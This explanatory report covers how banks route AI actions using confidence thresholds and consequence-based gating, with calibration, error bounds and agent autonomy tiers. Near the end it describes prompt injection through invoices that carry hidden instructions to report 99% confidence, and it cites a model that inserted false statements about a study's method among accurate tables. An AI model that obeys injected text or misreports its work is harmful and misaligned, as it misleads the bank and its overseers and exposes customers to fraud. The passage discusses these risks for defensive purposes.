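# Confidence Thresholds and Consequence-Based Gating for AI Decisions in Banking

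## How a bank decides which AI actions run without a person

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to catch fraudulent payments, assess borrowers and answer customers, and increasingly to carry out tasks such as updating records or preparing payments. For each action an AI system proposes, software called a routing system either runs it immediately, sends it to a member of staff or refuses it.

The bank writes the rules in the routing system. It can base them on how confident the model is in its output, or on what would happen if the action were wrong and whether the bank could undo it. Both approaches are forms of caution, but they often lead to different decisions about the same action.

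### One payment, from request to result

Suppose a customer uses a banking app to request a $9,000 payment to an account they have never paid before. The bank's systems collect the amount, the time of day, the phone in use and what the customer normally spends. A fraud model, trained on past payments that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent, uses these inputs to estimate the chance of fraud, say 3%.

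That estimate gives the bank an output and a confidence score. The output is "genuine", since that is the more likely answer. The confidence score, which is meant to show how likely the output is to be right, is 97%. This score is different from the fraud estimate, though the two are easy to confuse. A payment with a 98% chance of fraud also has a high confidence score, but its output is "fraud". Confidence is lowest when the chance of fraud is 50%, because both answers are then equally likely.

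The routing system then checks the proposed action against the bank's rules, a step called the gate. If the bank lets payments through at 95% confidence or more, this one goes out in moments. At 90%, it would go to an analyst, who might phone the customer before releasing or stopping it. This is human review, in which a person checks a proposed action before it takes effect and can change or stop it. If the payee is on a list of accounts the bank must not pay, the routing system refuses the payment regardless of the model's output.

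The model and the gate are separate pieces of software, so a bank can tighten the gate without retraining the model. It can also put several gates behind one model, such as a stricter one for large business accounts. Some decisions happen too quickly for a person to review them first. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, gives the example of card-fraud systems that approve or decline a purchase within milliseconds. The bank has to set the limits for these systems in advance, and a person learns of the result afterwards.

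### Scoring, deciding and acting

The fraud model in this example only scores payments, and its score has no effect until a gate or an analyst uses it. Banks and payment firms of many sizes screen payments with machine-learning models, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

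The output of other models is the bank's answer to the customer. The Financial Stability Board describes credit models, mainly for cards and car loans, that approve or decline new applications and requests for a higher limit. Plenty of AI in lending doesn't make the final decision. One regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from a small firm's financial documents and drafts the credit proposal. It cut that work from more than a day to 15 minutes, and the bank's credit approvers use the draft as reference material.

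An AI agent plans steps and uses tools to change records, send messages or move money. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks a tool such as a database, looks at the result and revises its approach. A supplier-payment agent might open an invoice, look up the matching purchase order, compare the supplier's bank details with those on file, and release the money.

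An AI system can be an agent and still need a person's approval before its work takes effect. In one of the Financial Stability Board's case studies, a large international bank runs an agent that continuously watches for new fraud patterns and writes detection rules to stop them. It has helped to create or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year. But the agent only recommends new rules. The bank's fraud team reviews and approves each one before it goes live and could hurt a customer.

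Hsu and colleagues grade agents by how much they do without a person. They use five tiers, an idea borrowed from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Tier | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, with no power to act | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, on a person's command | Drafts an email about a fee change, which a relationship manager edits and sends |
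| T2 | Works through several steps, while a person approves every material action | Collects credit and income data for a loan application, and pauses before each write to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades, and escalates any that involve a restricted security |
| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time, inside limits that software enforces | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

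Routing is simple from T0 to T2 because a person performs or approves everything that matters. At T3, the bank needs a way to pick out the cases that require a person, and Hsu and colleagues say the risk at this tier lies in the handoff. At T4, the bank decides beforehand which actions fall within the limits.

### False alarms and missed cases

A system that sorts payments into genuine and fraudulent can treat a genuine payment as fraud (a false positive) or let a fraudulent one through (a false negative). These errors tend to harm different people.

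When a bank blocks a legitimate payment (a false positive), the customer is affected first and may have a card declined at a till or miss a rent deadline. The shop may lose the sale, the bank loses some goodwill, and an analyst spends time reviewing the payment. When the bank misses a fraudulent payment (a false negative), a criminal gets the money. Whether the bank or the customer bears the loss depends on the country, the type of payment and sometimes how careful the customer was.

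In lending, a "positive" is whatever the model is meant to detect. If that is future default, a false positive is a sound borrower whom the bank turns away, so the applicant doesn't get the loan and the bank earns no interest. A false negative is a loan that the borrower fails to repay, which loses the bank money and leaves the borrower in debt. With supplier invoices, a false positive affects a third party, because a genuine supplier has to wait for payment while the bank holds a good invoice.

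A single accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from missed frauds. In an invented batch of one million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. A model catches 900 of the frauds, misses 100, and flags 4,900 genuine payments by mistake. It is right 99.5% of the time, and its 5,000 errors inconvenience customers in 4,900 cases and allow theft in the other 100. A model that flagged nothing would be more accurate, at 99.9%, but would stop no fraud.

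Reported results often cover only one kind of error. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose model identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The case study does not include the number of healthy firms that the model flagged by mistake. Here a flag led to a conversation with the borrower, so a mistake would do little harm, but the omission would be serious if each flag froze an account.

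### Two rules and a running example

A confidence threshold is the model confidence score above which the system acts without a person. The bank sets the threshold and can use the same comparison for any output that comes with a score.

Under consequence-based gating, a bank decides whether an AI action needs a person's approval based on how much harm the action would do if wrong and how far that harm can be undone. If a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse, a person must approve the action first. The decision need not depend on the model's confidence.

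Banks can combine thresholds with consequence-based gating. The agent at T3 in the table uses a threshold to close low-scoring trading alerts, but it escalates any alert about a restricted security, however low the score.

To see where the rules differ, suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent can write an internal note on an invoice, place a temporary hold on its payment, or release a $2 million wire transfer. It proposes one of each, on three different invoices, all with a confidence score of 99.5%. If the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such outputs are right, about one in 200 proposals with that score is a mistake.

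A mistaken note misinforms a colleague until somebody corrects it, and a mistaken hold keeps a genuine supplier waiting until somebody lifts it. If the bank wires 2 million dollars to the wrong account, it depends on other people to get the money back.

All three actions run at a confidence threshold of 99%, and all three go to a person if the bank raises it to 99.9%. No single threshold can separate them, because their scores are identical. A consequence-based gate could let the note and the hold run and send the wire to a person, whatever their scores. It would also send all other wires of that size to a person, including the 199 in 200 that were fine.

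### How widely banks use agents

According to *The Mills Review* from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), financial firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Estimates of how far they have moved vary considerably by source.

In its report on the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation, Reuters (2026) said that 52% of survey respondents in the financial sector had actively adopted agentic AI. The figure comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. That share includes the 29% of respondents who were still piloting AI agents, while the other 23% had gone further.

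That survey covered 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 203 of them were fintechs, younger companies built around technology. The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions. Most of the gap came from firms still running pilots, since 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had moved past that stage. Over a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, participation was voluntary, and firms rated their own progress. The 52% was therefore probably too high for established banks when the survey closed, and it is now almost a year old.

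Later counts vary widely. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) cites research from January to July 2026 in which 13% of Hong Kong financial institutions had put agentic AI to use and another 56% planned to. The city's securities regulator looked at 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August and found 30% using agents and 25% piloting them (HK01, *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*).

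The most detailed evidence on what firms let agents do comes from the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Of the 105 firms that answered all the questions, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). When asked what the agents do, 80% reported decision support, 46% reported agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% reported agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

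The 2% seems to conflict with a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two sources probably define autonomy differently. An agent that pays small invoices within fixed limits has some autonomy, but the UK survey would likely count it under predefined rules.

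Banks have so far used AI mostly for internal work. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey were back-office functions, and firms tended to deploy it where they could limit the risk of error. Individual companies fit this pattern. Hsu and colleagues report that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after people have reviewed them.

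Fewer firms in the UK survey used agents for automated customer communications, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. DIGIT reports that, even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any of three tasks: executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) interprets this as reluctance to hand over high-impact decisions, which would include the 2-million-dollar wire.

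## How a confidence threshold works

The idea of a confidence threshold is much older than today's AI, and it began with machines that read bank checks.

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine should read deteriorated numerals printed in magnetic ink. Chow's design let the machine withhold its answer when the signal was too ambiguous. Researchers still call this "rejecting" a case, which means passing it on for a rescan or a manual inspection, not refusing a payment. Chow's paper and its sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), are both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

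### Chow's rule

Suppose that every error costs a bank $400 and every human review costs $20. A correct automatic decision costs nothing, and the reviewer always gets the answer right. If the model's output has a probability *p* of being right, the bank has two options:

- Acting automatically has an expected cost of $400 × (1 − *p*).
- Sending the case to a person costs $20.

Acting is cheaper than a review when $400 × (1 − *p*) is less than $20, or when *p* is above 95%. More generally, let *c* be the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, here 0.05. The bank should act when the chance of error, 1 − *p*, is less than *c* and send the case to a person when it is greater than *c*. The confidence threshold is therefore 1 − *c*.

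Each case adds its own cost to the total, so the bank gets the lowest total by picking the cheaper option every time. No other rule can do better if the probabilities are right and all errors cost the same, but in banking the costs of errors often differ.

If a review costs at least half as much as an error, a model with only two possible answers never needs a reviewer, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. The rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%.

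Researchers still measure new methods against Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) treats the rule as optimal and shows that a different method, based on how likely a case is under two probability distributions, can reproduce it for any review cost.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without a person. Selective risk is the average loss among those cases, which is their error rate if every error counts the same.

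In an invented example, a bank has 10,000 low-value fraud alerts. For each one, a model proposes either closing it or opening an investigation, and 500 of its proposals are wrong. The table compares three thresholds, using the same costs of $20 and $400.

| Threshold | Handled automatically | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk | Sent to a person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
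| 90% | 8,500 | 85% | 170 | 2.0% | 1,500 | $98,000 |
| 95% | 7,500 | 75% | 95 | 1.3% | 2,500 | $88,000 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 50% | 20 | 0.4% | 5,000 | $108,000 |

The 95% threshold is the cheapest of the three, as Chow's rule predicts. Automating everything would cost $200,000, and so would reviewing everything.

With a 95% threshold, the error rate among these automated decisions is 1.3% rather than 5%, because most of the alerts score well above the cut-off. Chow proved that this rate, the selective risk, can never exceed *c* if the probabilities are right. Errors are more common near the cut-off. The 2,500 alerts that score between 95% and 99% contain 75 errors, or 3%, compared with 0.4% for those above 99%.

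Each further cut in errors takes more work than the one before. When the bank raises the threshold from 90% to 95%, its analysts review 1,000 more alerts and prevent 75 errors, or one for every 13 reviews. Going from 95% to 99% prevents another 75 errors but takes 2,500 more reviews, or 33 for each error. Chow showed that, at any threshold, sending one more case to a person prevents *c* errors on average, which at 99% is one error per hundred reviews.

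Some banks can't express errors and reviews in the same unit. An analyst's hour has a price, but it is harder to price a customer's distress at a blocked card. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, examined two alternatives that avoid the problem. A bank can set a maximum selective risk and automate as many cases as it allows, or it can set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible. The researchers proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system acts whenever the expected loss is below a cut-off. (Cases exactly on the cut-off may require a random choice.)

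A bank that accepts a selective risk of at most 1.5% would choose the 95% threshold from the three in the table. So would a bank whose analysts can review only 2,500 alerts.

### Where the scores come from

A fraud or credit classifier calculates its score directly. If it is a neural network, it produces a raw number called a logit for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 100%. The largest is the confidence score.

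Large language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next word or piece of a word. These probabilities are an awkward measure of whether an answer is right, because there may be many ways to word the same correct answer, so developers use other methods.

One way to get a confidence score is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. If nine runs out of ten extract the same account number from an invoice, the score is 90%. Ten runs take ten times as much computing as one, and the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that misreads a smudged digit the same way every time would score 100%. The Financial Stability Board lists accuracy and stability as separate dimensions of performance for a similar reason, and warns that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a language model's output.

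A developer can also ask the model to include a confidence figure with its answer. This is easy to do, but the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match how often the model is correct. The figures may also cluster at a few round numbers, such as 90% and 95%, which leaves the bank few useful thresholds to choose from.

The last common source is a separate verifier, which can be another model or ordinary software. It estimates whether the finished output is right. On an invoice, it might check that the items add up to the total and that the supplier's name matches the account. A verifier can catch mistakes that the first model repeats consistently, though two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

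A raw score from any of these sources may need conversion before the bank can treat it as a probability. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routing system for AI agents that converts the score for each action the agent proposes before any rule uses it.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Chow's rule relies on calibrated scores, which means that about 99% of the outputs scored at 99% should be right. If a model is overconfident, a 95% threshold lets through cases that the bank should have reviewed.

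*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer and reports that this gave better results on remote-sensing images. A bank could use one threshold for "genuine" and another for "fraud" if its model is overconfident about only one of them.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts group outputs into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs:

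ECE = Σ (outputs in the band ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average score|

Suppose that a model extracts 1,000 fields from loan documents and staff check them all.

| Score band | Fields | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and above | 600 | 99% | 96% | 3 points | 1.8 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 0.5 |

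The ECE is 3.8 percentage points. The top band has the smallest gap but is probably the most worrying. Its 600 fields have an average score of 99%, so the bank would expect six errors, but there are 24. A bank that automates only high scores should check calibration in that range separately. The ECE also depends on where the analysts draw the bands, since overconfident and underconfident outputs in the same band can cancel out.

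A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for routing. The model got 906 of the 1,000 fields right, so if it had given every field a score of 90.6%, its ECE would have been zero, but no threshold could have separated the right fields from the wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

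### Correcting the scores

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. They collect labeled cases that the model did not see in training, compare its scores with the known outcomes, and fit a correction to the scores.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before softmax converts them to probabilities. If the logit for "genuine" is 4 higher than the logit for "fraud", the confidence score is 98.2%. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the score to 88.1%. Developers choose the temperature that makes the scores best fit the labeled cases, and they don't need many cases because they're estimating only one number. But a temperature that lowers high scores also lowers the rest, so it can't fix the model in the table, which is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones.

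Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but needs more data. It replaces each raw score with the share of cases with similar scores that the model got right, while ensuring that a higher raw score never receives a lower corrected one. Suppose the model was right on 78 of the 100 cases it scored near 80%, but only 74 of the 100 it scored near 85%. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a score of 76%. The method can mislead at the top of the range. If the model happened to be right on all of the 50 highest-scoring cases, their corrected score would be 100%.

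Zhang and colleagues applied isotonic regression in a simulation, using 40,000 actions to fit the correction. It reduced ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%. This difference makes sense because recalibration changes the confidence scores but adds almost no information about which cases are wrong. The researchers generated the raw scores themselves, so a bank should not expect the same percentages.

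Whether recalibration changes any decisions depends on how the bank chose its threshold. If the bank sends the 2,500 lowest-scoring alerts to analysts, recalibration makes little difference, because the order of the alerts stays the same apart from ties. Franc and colleagues showed that the right order is enough to build the best rule of this kind. But if the bank derived a 95% threshold from its costs, decisions scored at 95% have to be correct about 95% of the time.

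Corrections may not carry over to new kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues cite RAGScope, a tool that decides whether to accept a language model's answer, send it for review or pass it to a more expensive verifier. RAGScope performed poorly on documents from new sources but recovered with 100 to 200 labeled examples from each source.

### Guarantees from a limited sample

The selective risk a bank measures on its test data is only an estimate. In the alert example, 20 of the 5,000 alerts above the 99% threshold were errors, but the next 5,000 could contain more. Statistical bounds add a margin for this uncertainty.

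One bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, works for any loss between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than:

measured risk + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n* )

Here *n* is the number of test cases above the threshold. With 5,000 alerts, the margin is 1.7 points, so the bank can be 95% certain that the true error rate is at most 2.1%. If it tested 20 thresholds and picked the one it preferred, it must allow for the chance that this threshold did well by luck, which raises the limit to 2.8%. When each decision is simply right or wrong, an exact calculation for a single threshold gives a much tighter limit of about 0.6%.

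Zhang and colleagues tested the Hoeffding method with 20 possible thresholds and a certainty of 90%. They measured loss as the harm done by an error, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 40,000 test records, the margin was about one percentage point, and the lowest limit the method could certify was 1.4%. At that limit, it automated 62% of actions, and the true risk was 0.35%. With 160,000 records, it could certify a limit of 0.9%. The true risk never exceeded the certified limit in their tests, but the guarantee required a lot of data and was very cautious.

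Conformal risk control is another way to choose a threshold. The bank sets a limit on the expected loss, adds one imaginary worst-case result to the test data, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss within the limit. The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The share of all alerts that the system handles wrongly meets this requirement. Selective risk doesn't, because a higher threshold removes correct decisions as well as errors, so the error rate among the remaining cases can rise.

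Suppose the bank wants this share to be at most 1%. At the 90% threshold there were 170 errors, which gives (170 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1), or 1.71%, which is too high. At the 95% threshold there were 95 errors, which gives (95 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1), or 0.96%, which is within the limit.

This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of collecting test data, choosing a threshold and using it. A bank with unlucky test data could end up above 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as weaker than their own bound, which holds with a stated probability for the threshold the bank uses.

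Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases and that the labels are right. The bank must also finalize its scoring method before it collects the test data. Hoeffding's inequality further assumes that cases are independent. This condition is hard to meet for AI agents, since one early mistake can affect every later step of a task. When Zhang and colleagues tested their bound, they used only one randomly chosen step from each task. Fraud alerts have a similar problem, because a hundred alerts from one criminal group provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

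A guarantee also applies only to the automated cases as a whole, so selective risk could be 0.4% overall but several times higher for customers who have just opened an account.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats human review as a fixed cost, and its simple version assumes that the reviewer is always right. But analysts do better on some cases than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by sending a case to a person only if that person is likely to do better than the model by enough to justify the cost of review.

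*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a slightly extended version of Chow's rule, in which the cost of rejection, *c*(*x*), varies with the case *x*. To use this rule for deferring, the bank can set *c*(*x*) to the reviewer's chance of error on that case plus the cost of the review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system then defers when the model's chance of error is higher than *c*(*x*). If reviewers are equally accurate on every case and always cost the same, the rule reduces to an ordinary threshold.

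Two cases show how the results can differ. Suppose a review costs 1% as much as an error and the bank's threshold is 95%.

- A model extracts the income from a payslip in a language that the analyst reads poorly. The model has a 90% chance of being right and the analyst 80%. The threshold sends the payslip to the analyst, who is more likely to get it wrong.
- A model judges an unusual payment to be genuine, with a 97% chance of being right. An analyst who phones the customer would be right 99.5% of the time. The threshold lets the payment through, although the model's 3% chance of error is double the combined 1.5% for the analyst's errors and time.

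A deferral system would make the opposite choice in both cases. To build one, the bank needs past cases for which it knows the model's output, the analyst's decision and the right answer. A bank that has used a threshold for years may have few such records for high-scoring cases, because its analysts have mostly seen low-scoring ones. Estimates of the analysts' accuracy also go out of date when staff change or the workload grows.

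The fallback can be another model instead of a person. Zhang and colleagues mention REFLEX, a system in which a fast model makes routine decisions and calls a stronger language model when its confidence is low.

### Where a threshold suits banking

A threshold works best when a bank has many similar cases, mistakes cost roughly the same, and staff can correct them cheaply. The Financial Stability Board gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person might step in to oversee an otherwise automated system.

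Confidence thresholds suit data extraction from documents because the model can score each field separately, and an employee can check only the doubtful ones against the original. The bank has to decide whether its threshold applies to a field or a whole document. If a form has ten fields, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole form has only about a 90% chance of being right.

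A confidence threshold also suits low-value alerts, provided that closing one by mistake does limited damage. It suits sorting incoming work too, because if a model sends a card complaint to the mortgage team, somebody can forward it. The same applies to the internal note in the supplier-invoice example, which a colleague can correct.

A threshold appeals to the people who run these systems largely because it is a single number. A manager can easily explain it to an auditor and use it to control the workload directly. If five analysts are off sick, the bank can lower the threshold for the day and estimate from past data how many extra errors to expect. That flexibility can be a temptation, and the Financial Stability Board says it is generally better to set performance thresholds before a system produces its outputs than to decide afterwards what was good enough.

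If the scores are calibrated, the bank can also estimate how many errors its automated decisions contain without finding any of them. A decision scored at 98% contributes 0.02 expected errors, and the bank adds these up across all automated decisions. Chow similarly showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, and suggested comparing predicted with observed results to test a model's assumptions.

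To make that comparison, the bank has to check cases its staff would otherwise never see. Suppose it automates the 7,500 alerts above the 95% threshold and has analysts check a random 500 of them. At the expected error rate of 1.3%, they should find six or seven mistakes. If they find 20, the scores probably need recalibrating, and the bank should raise the threshold until it has recalibrated them.

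## What a calibrated score leaves out

Calibration describes a large group of cases, but a bank acts on one payment at a time. Even when 99% of the outputs scored at 99% are right, the score can mislead the bank about a particular payment.

### Large payments can fail more often than the rest

Suppose a model gives 10,000 payments a score of 99%, and 100 of them turn out to be wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated, but 20 of the errors are among the 200 largest payments, so 10% of those payments are wrong. The table adds invented payment sizes and assumes that the wrong payments are of average size for their group.

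| Group | Payments | Wrong | Error rate | Average size | Money in wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 largest | 200 | 20 | 10% | $400,000 | $8,000,000 |
| All others | 9,800 | 80 | 0.8% | $3,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | $10,940 | $8,240,000 |

The bank gets 1% of these payments wrong by count but 7.5% by value, because the 20 large errors account for 97% of the misdirected money. Expected calibration error would be zero here because it isn't weighted by payment size.

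This pattern is plausible in practice because a model sees few large payments in training and criminals have more to gain from them. Language models' calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks and found them most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When hard and easy tests are mixed, these errors partly cancel out, so a model looks better calibrated on average than it is on either kind.

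### The score may be about a different question

Suppose an AI agent reads the account number on a supplier's invoice and gives its reading a score of 99.5%. The score is about whether the agent copied the number correctly. The bank wants to know whether to pay, and a correctly read invoice may still be:

- fraudulent, because a criminal copied a real supplier's layout and put in a different account number
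- stale, because the supplier has since changed banks or withdrawn the invoice
- a duplicate of one that the bank paid last week
- unauthorized, because nobody with the power to approve the purchase did so

None of these is a reading error, so the bank could compare thousands of extracted numbers with the originals, find the score perfectly calibrated, and still pay criminals. If one in 100 correctly read invoices has one of these problems, the chance that a payment is right is 99.5% × 99%, or about 98.5%. The risk of a wrong payment is then about 1.5%, three times the 0.5% implied by the score.

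Authorization is a particular problem for agents. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, while a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. Once an agent can send such an instruction, the parties need to know who authorized it and what limits applied. That information is in the bank's records, so the agent can't get it by reading the invoice more carefully.

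An agent's score can also refer to a single step when the bank cares about the whole task. An agent may be right to look up a purchase order next and still go on to pay the wrong supplier. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measures confidence against the task's final outcome instead, partly because several actions may be reasonable at any step, which makes it hard to define the "correct" one.

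Accuracy in one part of an answer does not guarantee accuracy in the rest. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 model, while helping to prepare that paper, produced accurate tables of results along with three false statements about how the study worked, in much the same tone. Sánchez found the false statements by checking the source documents. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but a bank that verified only the numbers would have missed the false statements.

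### Conditions change after calibration

A bank calibrates a model on past cases, so that among payments it scores as 99% likely to be genuine, 99 are genuine for every one that is fraudulent. If criminals then triple their attempts and nothing else changes, there are 99 genuine payments for every three fraudulent ones, so only 97.1% are genuine. The model still scores each payment at 99% because each one looks the same as before.

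Calibration can also worsen when the work gets harder. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three language models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from two sets, one harder than the other. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by two to three percentage points. A bank could see the same effect if it calibrates an agent on simple domestic invoices and then gives it foreign ones.

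Sometimes the bank itself causes the change, for example by switching to a new model. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) compared two leading models on 2,465 judgments about police reports of car crashes. One model's probabilities were too high overall and the other's were too low, so a correction fitted to one would have made the other worse.

Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models a few labeled examples and then asked whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or AI-generated. They ran the test six times with different examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits, although some of that was random variation between runs.

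### Fraudsters and documents can push the score up

Criminals, unlike ordinary customers, choose their payments to get past a fraud model. They can send small test payments, see which ones go through, and adjust the amount, timing or payee. Suppose a model gives a safe score to only 1% of fraudulent attempts. A criminal who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The bank measured the 1% on past fraud, so it doesn't account for what this criminal learns from testing.

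New tools for making fakes cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialized detectors of AI-generated images were less accurate on images from generators they had not seen before. In their own test, one general-purpose model, Llama 4 Maverick, detected only 9% of the portraits made with ChatGPT. It classified almost everything as real, including 98.5% of the real photographs. A bank that used such a model to check selfies from new customers would get very few false alarms, but it would also miss most fakes like these.

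The text a language model reads can also affect its stated confidence. An invoice might include a claim that the finance director has already confirmed the new account details, or a hidden instruction to report 99% confidence, an attack known as prompt injection. The model receives both the supplier's words and the bank's instructions as text, and may not distinguish between them. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it.

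Stated confidence can shift even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 software tasks and asked other agents built on the same models to estimate the chance of success. On one task, an agent that had seen only the problem and the existing code estimated a 45% chance. Another agent that had also seen the proposed solution estimated 82% because the code looked plausible, but the solution failed.

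When the researchers told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for those that didn't. Its average estimate moved closer to the truth, but the model became no better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

### One fault can repeat across many cases

Suppose a bank automates 1,000 payments a day, each with a calibrated score of 99%. If the errors are independent, the bank should expect about ten errors a day, and it would see more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. But the score would be equally well calibrated if the model made no errors on 99 days and got all 1,000 payments wrong on the hundredth.

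Real systems fall between these extremes. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, a model might read the customer reference as the account number on each one. Each misreading could have a high score, and the bank might process hundreds before anyone complained. A bank that plans for ten scattered errors a day may not have the staff or cash to handle hundreds at once.

Models tend to fail on the same cases, which limits the benefit of using several. Sánchez gave 41 finance questions to models from six companies and found that the models' errors were positively correlated. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that a majority got wrong was 47% under the original grading but only 14% under a provisional regrading. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but some overlap appeared under both gradings.

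Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, three models predicted whether each task would succeed or fail before any work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A bank that treated agreement between models as confirmation would have accepted mostly wrong predictions in these tests.

A fault in a widely used model could affect many banks on the same day. The Financial Stability Board wants financial institutions to manage the risk of relying on a few AI suppliers.

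### Errors add up over a chain of steps

Errors build up over an agent's steps as they do over the fields of a form. If an agent takes 30 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 74% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole task, it would need to get each step right about 99.97% of the time.

On Sánchez's finance questions, models became less accurate as they had to link more facts. Each question required two to five facts from a collection of synthetic documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. When the collection contained only the relevant documents, all six models answered every two-fact question correctly, but they got 55% to 86% of the five-fact questions right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the range for five-fact questions was 38% to 71%. There were only seven five-fact questions, and Sánchez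 did not prove that each one needed all five facts.

Simple multiplication can overstate the problem, because agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover. This makes their confidence along the way hard to interpret. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how often a successful attempt had higher confidence than a failed one, where 50% is chance. The figure was at most about 60% halfway through and 85% at the end. On one set of web-research questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts, so their early confidence often concerned a line of search they later dropped.

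A bank can use the final score if the agent is writing a report, since no one has acted on the report yet. If the agent sends money halfway through a task, the final score comes too late to prevent the payment.

### How well language models predict their own success

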